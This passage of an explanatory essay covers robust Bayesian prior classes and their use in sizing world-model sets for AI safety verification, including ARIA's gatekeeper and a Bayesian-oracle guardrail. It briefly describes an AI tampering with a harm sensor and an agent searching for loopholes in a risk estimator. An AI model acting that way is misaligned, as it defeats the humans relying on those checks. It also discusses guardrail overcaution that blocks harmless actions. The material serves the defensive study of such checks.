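A small threshold may also matter little. In a breast cancer screening example, the best schedule under the base model starts at age 59 and repeats every 15 months. Slight changes to the model make other schedules better, but the leading schedules have nearly the same expected loss. Watson and Holmes, following Kadane and Srinivasan, distinguish a robust decision, in which the best action stays the same, from a robust loss, in which the expected loss of the chosen action stays roughly the same. The screening example has a robust loss but not a robust decision, which might reasonably satisfy a health service that cares about outcomes.

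### Performance against sensitivity

In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) place one neighborhood around the posterior and another around the data model, then choose the action with the lowest worst-case loss. For small neighborhoods, that loss is approximately the expected loss plus a penalty for sensitivity to the posterior and another for sensitivity to the data model, with weights set by the sizes of the neighborhoods. Larger neighborhoods therefore lead to actions that perform slightly worse on average but depend less on the model.

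Their example is a seller who sets a price p when average demand is a + bp. The seller's posterior means for a and b are 5 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 2.5, and demand varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3. Expected revenue is highest at a price of $5, where it is $12.50. By their formulas, lowering the price to $4 costs the seller 50 cents of expected revenue but cuts sensitivity to the posterior by 36% and sensitivity to the data model by 20%.

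Such a calculation shows how much revenue the seller gives up at each neighborhood size, but no rule determines how much the seller should give up. Choosing the size this way also changes what it means. Watson and Holmes note that economists can interpret a set of priors as describing someone's aversion to uncertainty. Two sellers with the same evidence could then use different neighborhoods because one is more cautious, and neither neighborhood would describe what is known about demand.

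Gotoh and colleagues also find that sensitivity to the posterior vanishes as the data determine a and b, whereas sensitivity to the data model generally does not. If an analyst keeps the same radius for both, nearly all the remaining sensitivity will eventually come from the data model.

### When updating enlarges the class

Even a well-justified size may not be the one that determines the decision. In Lim's example, a policy's effect in a study population is −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect θ in the target population is within 1 of that value, but one cannot learn from the study where in that range it lies. The class contains every prior that fits this description and gives θ a mean of zero.

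Suppose the study reveals its own effect exactly. After a bad result, the lowest posterior mean of θ is −3, which comes from a prior that puts θ at −3 or 3. After a good result, the lowest is 1, which comes from a prior that puts θ at −1 or 1. These two worst cases average −1, although every prior in the class has a mean of zero. Someone who plans for the worst posterior after each result is therefore acting as if the class also contained a prior with mean −1, which the analyst had excluded.

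Lim proves a condition under which this cannot happen, for classes whose priors all predict the data equally well. The analyst must group together values of θ that the data cannot distinguish, fix the probability of each group, and choose a set of distributions separately within each one. Contamination can meet this condition if the analyst mixes in the share ε within every group. A KL neighborhood around the whole prior generally does not, because it lets the probabilities of the groups change. The condition restricts how the analyst builds the class but does not determine ε or the radius.

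### Is ε as arbitrary as a prior?

Critics of Bayesian statistics object that the choice of a prior is arbitrary. A contamination class seems to add more arbitrary choices, since the analyst must choose a base prior, an ε and a set of allowed contaminations.

One reply is that an error in ε affects the range in a known direction. If the set of allowed contaminations includes the base prior and all averages of its members, every prior in the class with ε = 0.1 also belongs to the class with ε = 0.2. Too large an ε can therefore only make the range too wide, whereas a badly chosen single prior can shift the answer in either direction without warning. This protects an analyst who is willing to overestimate ε, but not one who picks 0.1 because other papers did.

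Contrary to another objection, putting a probability distribution on an uncertain ε does not reduce a contamination class to the single prior that the method set out to avoid. Suppose an analyst thinks that ε is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and allows any q in each case. Averaging the two gives 0.9π0 + 0.1q, where q can again be any distribution. This is the contamination class with ε equal to its average, 0.1. If the analyst can give only a range for ε, the class with the largest value contains all the others. Neither case requires a further distribution, but the analyst must still supply the average or largest value of ε.

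To get back to a single prior, the analyst would also need a distribution over q. Bayesians can reasonably ask why someone who can state ε should refuse to state that distribution too. Lim's work gives an answer for priors that all predict the data equally well. The data never change a distribution over such priors, so an arbitrary initial choice permanently affects the answer. When the priors make different predictions, the data shift weight toward those that predicted better, much as Type-II maximum likelihood selects the best-fitting prior, and the case for averaging is stronger.

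Ruggeri also complains that mathematical convenience shaped many classes more than ease of elicitation did, which is harder to answer. Berger's criteria include easy computation, and a range nobody can compute is useless. But choosing which q to allow for convenience can affect the conclusion more than the disputed choice of ε. At x = 3, allowing any q instead of only unimodal ones lowers the ε at which the conclusion changes from 0.075 to 0.0085, a factor of about nine, while the values of ε in the published examples differ by a factor of two.

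## Sizing sets of world models for AI verification

Some AI researchers want proof that an AI system is safe before anyone deploys it. Such a proof holds only relative to a description of the world, which these researchers allow to be a set of models. Someone then has to decide how large the set should be.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how to verify an AI system using a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the modeled world, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a distribution over models. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, allow too many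 possible effects rather than too few.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, began a program on this idea in 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's founding document, describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after a checker has accepted a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit for every condition in a stated family. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the program's first call for proposals, likewise requires the limit to hold "for all models in the class" and calls credal sets "an elegant baseline" for combining probability with uncertainty that has no probabilities attached. Dalrymple wants both because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution.

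The program's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. Models with imprecise probabilities remain a goal, but they matter less for software, whose code largely determines its behavior, than for a power grid or an epidemic. Neither edition of the thesis gives a rule for how large the class of models should be.

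### Uncertainty between models and within a model

Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. When that set is a credal set, the model is a credal world model, and the imprecision lies within that one model. A class of priors over several world models instead expresses doubt about which model is true.

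Whether a probability is fixed or can change over time affects how much can be learned from data. Suppose a pump's daily probability of failure is between 0 and 0.001. If the probability is fixed but unknown, with a uniform prior over that range, then after 10,000 days without a failure the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 days is about 9%. If the probability can change from day to day in any way within the range, that chance could be as high as 63%, and the 10,000 days without a failure don't lower this upper bound.

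Robust Bayesian theory mostly concerns a fixed unknown. If Pericchi is right that errors in the data model typically matter more, the best-developed theory addresses the less important part of the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use sets within a model mainly to represent human behavior, because they doubt that any model could predict people accurately and still be interpretable. The modeler would instead define a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them.

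Errors within a model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. They conclude that a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37%. If ε were instead the probability that the whole model is wrong, the bound would be 99.9% for any number of steps.

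The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far, which is a stronger condition than the one they state. Suppose the model is wrong at exactly one of the 1,000 steps, and each step is equally likely to be the one. The chance of an error at any given step is 0.001, which meets their stated condition, but the model is certain to fail.

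### The Bayesian oracle bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule for deciding which models to keep. Its proposed system has a list of theories, each a complete probabilistic model of the observations, and updates their weights by Bayes' theorem. Before the AI acts, the system finds the theory that assigns the highest probability to harm among those still plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

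The rule works because the posterior weight of the true theory rarely falls far. Call that weight P\*. When a new observation z arrives, 1/P\* is multiplied by m(z)/f\*(z), where m(z) is the probability of z averaged over all theories and f\*(z) is its probability under the true one. The average of this factor, over the observations that the true theory generates, is

Σ f\*(z) × m(z)/f\*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1,

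so 1/P\* does not rise on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory therefore never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.001, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior weight never drops below 0.00005.

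The system ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, the true theory is always among those kept, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest harm probability among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true harm probability. The prior must give the true theory some weight but need not be accurate, and the observations need not be independent.

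The number α determines the size of the set, and choosing it safely requires a lower limit on the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with 1,024 equally weighted theories, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.00005. With α close to 0, the system blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent.

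Bengio and colleagues do not analyze errors in the prior, but the classical classes show what such errors would do. Suppose the system's actual prior, perhaps stored in a neural network, is known only to lie near a base prior π0 that gives the true theory a weight of 0.001. The guarantee then has to use the lowest weight that the class allows:

- Under contamination with ε = 0.01, the lowest weight is 0.00099, so α needs to be only 1% smaller.
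- Under a density ratio with k = 10, it is 0.0001, so α must be about ten times smaller.
- Under total variation with ε = 0.01, it is zero, and no α gives a guarantee.

If π0 gives the true theory no weight, that theory's lowest weight is zero in all three classes. A designer could avoid this by using the prior (1 − ε)π0 + εq, with a q that gives every listed theory some weight.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the zero-weight case with coins. The true coin is fair, but the prior gives it no weight and is split equally between a coin biased toward heads and one equally biased toward tails. The posterior keeps swinging from near certainty in one wrong theory to near certainty in the other. If each biased coin lands on its favored side 90% of the time, three more heads than tails gives odds of 729 to 1 for the heads-biased coin. If one of the two theories implied harm, the system's verdict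 on the same action would keep changing by chance alone.

### Three models of a power grid

Electricity grids are among the applications that Dalrymple suggests. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way of switching power lines, and engineers have three world models:

- In the stable model, the grid settles quickly after each switch, and the probability of harm is one in a million.
- In the slow model, the grid takes longer to settle, but the probability of harm is the same.
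- In the cascade model, one overloaded line can trip others, and the probability of harm is one half.

The engineers can run tests at normal load, which the grid passes with probability 0.9 under the stable and cascade models and 0.45 under the slow model. They can also run overload tests, which the grid passes with probability 0.9 under the stable and slow models and 0.45 under the cascade model. The limit on harm is 100 in a million, a figure Dalrymple uses in an example specification.

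One base prior gives the stable, slow and cascade models weights of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Another gives the two safe models, stable and slow, 0.5 each and the cascade model 0. The grid passes ten normal tests and then ten overload tests. The table shows, in millionths, the probability of harm under each base prior and the upper probability over two classes of priors around it.

| Prior or class | Before tests | After normal tests | After overload tests too |
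|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade weight 0.001: base prior | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.01, any q on the three models | 5,500 | 10,900 | 12 |
| Density ratio, k = 10 | 5,000 | 9,800 | 11 |
| Cascade weight 0: base prior | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.01, any q on the three models | 5,000 | 9,900 | 11 |
| Density ratio, any k | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The worst contamination puts all its weight on the cascade model. Before the tests, that model's weight is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011, and the probability of harm is half of that. Each normal test that the grid passes halves the weight of the slow model relative to the other two, and each overload test it passes does the same to the cascade model.

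ARIA's criterion has no weights, so while the cascade model is in the class, the harm probability to beat is one half, however unlikely the model is. The system of Bengio and colleagues also gives a bound of one half until the evidence removes the model. With δ = 0.05 and α = 0.00004, the grid must pass six overload tests after the normal ones before the system drops the cascade model and its bound falls to one in a million. The base prior alone would meet the limit after four overload tests, and both classes would meet it after seven.

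### Judging the size by its effect on harm

A general distance from the base prior is a poor measure of size here. Moving a weight of 0.4 from the stable model to the slow one is a large change in total variation, but it leaves the probability of harm before the tests at 500 in a million. Moving 0.001 from the stable model to the cascade model doubles that probability.

But the comparison has to include the data. After the normal tests, the large shift between the two safe models raises the probability of harm from 1,000 to 4,900 in a million. The tests nearly rule out the slow model, so a prior that favored it leaves little weight on the stable model to offset the cascade model. An analyst who ignored disagreements between the safe models because they agree about harm would miss this increase.

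Measuring size by the posterior probability of harm is an inference from the statistics. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that the detail a world model needs depends on the safety specification. Bengio and colleagues also found that an overall success rate can hide the important failures. With large α, their bound was at least as high as the true harm probability more often than the theorem required, but it was usually too low for actions that would cause harm half the time. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions.

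### Models with no weight, and data that do not help

Bengio and colleagues state that the true theory needs positive prior weight, but a density-ratio class cannot supply it if the base prior gives that theory zero. With zero weight on the cascade model, the upper probability of harm is one in a million for every k, even if the cascade model is true and the real probability is one half.

Both editions of the ARIA thesis propose, as a separate safeguard, checking during operation whether observations still fit the model. If the cascade model were true, the grid would pass about 9 of 20 overload tests, whereas both safe models predict about 18. Under the safe models, the probability of 9 or fewer passes is below one in a million, so the engineers would know that something was wrong, although they could not use Bayes' theorem to identify it. At normal load, the same check would not detect the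 problem.

The normal tests also show that more data doesn't always tighten a bound. They double the upper probability of harm in every row where the cascade model can have weight, and further normal tests would never bring it back down. They give the engineers a lot of evidence about the slow model but none about whether the grid is stable or prone to cascades.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case of this kind involving an AI system. Under one theory, a variable records whether harm has occurred, and under another, whether a sensor has reported harm. The two theories make identical predictions while the sensor works, so data cannot change their relative weight until it fails, possibly because the AI tampered with it. With a small enough α, the system is likely to keep both theories and can block the first act of tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

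Imprecision within a model has a similar effect. Suppose the stable model allows the probability of harm to be anything up to 500 in a million each time the AI switches a line. Even if tests proved that the stable model is correct, the upper probability would be 500 in a million, five times the limit. The engineers would need evidence about the grid's behavior that justified a narrower range.

### Restrictions on the contamination

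The worst contamination puts all of the doubtful 1% on the most dangerous model, which an analyst might consider unreasonable. If q may not give the cascade model more weight than either safe model, the cascade model gets at most a third of q, and the upper probability of harm before the tests falls from 5,500 to 2,200 in a million.

This restriction assumes that the engineers' errors are no more likely to be dangerous than harmless. That is a claim about safety, and the normal tests cannot support it. A record of earlier grid models might support it if the record showed how often the behavior those models omitted turned out to be dangerous.

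However, q has to be restricted somehow. So far it has been limited to the three listed models, but the true model may be one that nobody listed. Suppose q can be any model, including one that predicts every test result perfectly and makes harm certain. With ε = 0.01, the upper probability of harm is 1% before the tests, 5% after the normal tests and 14% after the overload tests, and it approaches 100% as more tests succeed. If unlisted models can predict the tests no better than the stable model does, the upper probability is 2% after the normal tests, and the overload tests do not lower it.

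Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model makes them explicit. Ammann adds that, as verification expands, trust will depend on specifications and the assumptions around them, so people must be able to audit both. Neither source treats the choice of q as one of these assumptions, but the statistics support doing so.

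### The ε at which a certificate fails

A verifier could use the threshold calculation from the previous section to report how much doubt about the prior it can allow before its conclusion no longer holds. The table gives the smallest ε at which the upper probability of harm reaches 100 in a million, for the base prior that gives the cascade model no weight.

| Allowed contamination | Before tests | After normal tests | After overload tests too |
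|---|---|---|---|
| Any q on the three models | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| No more weight on the cascade model than on either safe one | 0.0006 | 0.0003 | 0.28 |
| Unlisted models too, if they predict the tests no better than the stable model | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

After all 20 tests, a certificate could truthfully state that it holds for any ε below 9%, or below 0.005%, depending on which q it covers, so it would have to specify q. The 9% figure assumes that the list of models is complete. To rely on the 0.005% figure, someone must be at least 99.995% sure that the list omits no dangerous model of this kind. Giving a threshold for k instead would be worse, because with this base prior the class meets the limit for every k.

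Dalrymple and colleagues want the strength of a guarantee to reflect how reliable the world model is, and their (1 − ε)^n example does this for errors at each step. None of the AI sources proposes reporting the ε at which a certificate fails.

### Large, learned hypothesis spaces

The grid example has three models and exact arithmetic. The kind of system Bengio and colleagues envision would learn from data over an enormous space of theories, and there are good reasons to doubt that we can infer much about it from small problems.

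One problem is that the true theory's prior weight could be extremely small. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior weight, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is about 1 in 10^301, and α has to be smaller still. This is less of a problem for theories that predict the data badly, because evidence against them accumulates quickly. Each overload test that the grid passes halves the weight of the cascade model, so even 1,000 halvings take only 1,000 tests.

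Theories that predict the data well are harder to remove. For every safe theory, there is a variant that makes the same predictions up to the proposed action and then predicts disaster. If describing the variant takes 20 more bits, its weight stays at about a millionth of the original's until someone takes the action. That is still far greater than α, so the system keeps the variant and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, noting that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior. Averaging over theories avoids the overcaution, since the variant then adds only about one in a million to the probability of harm, but the average can be far below the probability of harm under the true theory.

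It is also hard to justify a value of ε for a learned prior. The earlier methods relied on an expert who could say how wrong a stated probability might be, or on the track record of similar products. When a neural network represents the weights of theories implicitly, there are no stated probabilities for an expert to assess. The proofs may not even apply, because they need a countable list of theories and a network's adjustable parameters form a continuum. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the oracle paper, says that further work has to begin with this requirement and the requirement that the list include the true theory.

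The most serious difference may be that the system would only approximate the posterior. Classical neighborhoods allow for errors in the prior but not in the calculation, and an AI system that chooses its own actions can seek out calculation errors. If the risk estimate is badly wrong for one action in a million, random testing will probably miss that action, but an agent that searches a million actions for the most rewarding one may find it. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

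These objections apply most strongly to taking a numerical ε or k from the classical literature. Other results do not depend on the number of theories. A theory with zero prior weight still has zero weight after updating by Bayes' theorem, and data cannot distinguish theories that predict the same observations. For a given q-class, the upper probability of harm is still reached by putting all the contamination on one theory, which combines a high probability of harm with a good fit to the data.

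In the grid example, finding the worst theory means checking three cases. In a learned space it requires a search, which Bengio and colleagues list as another unsolved problem. If the search misses the worst theory, the upper probability will be too low and the certificate would overstate the system's safety.
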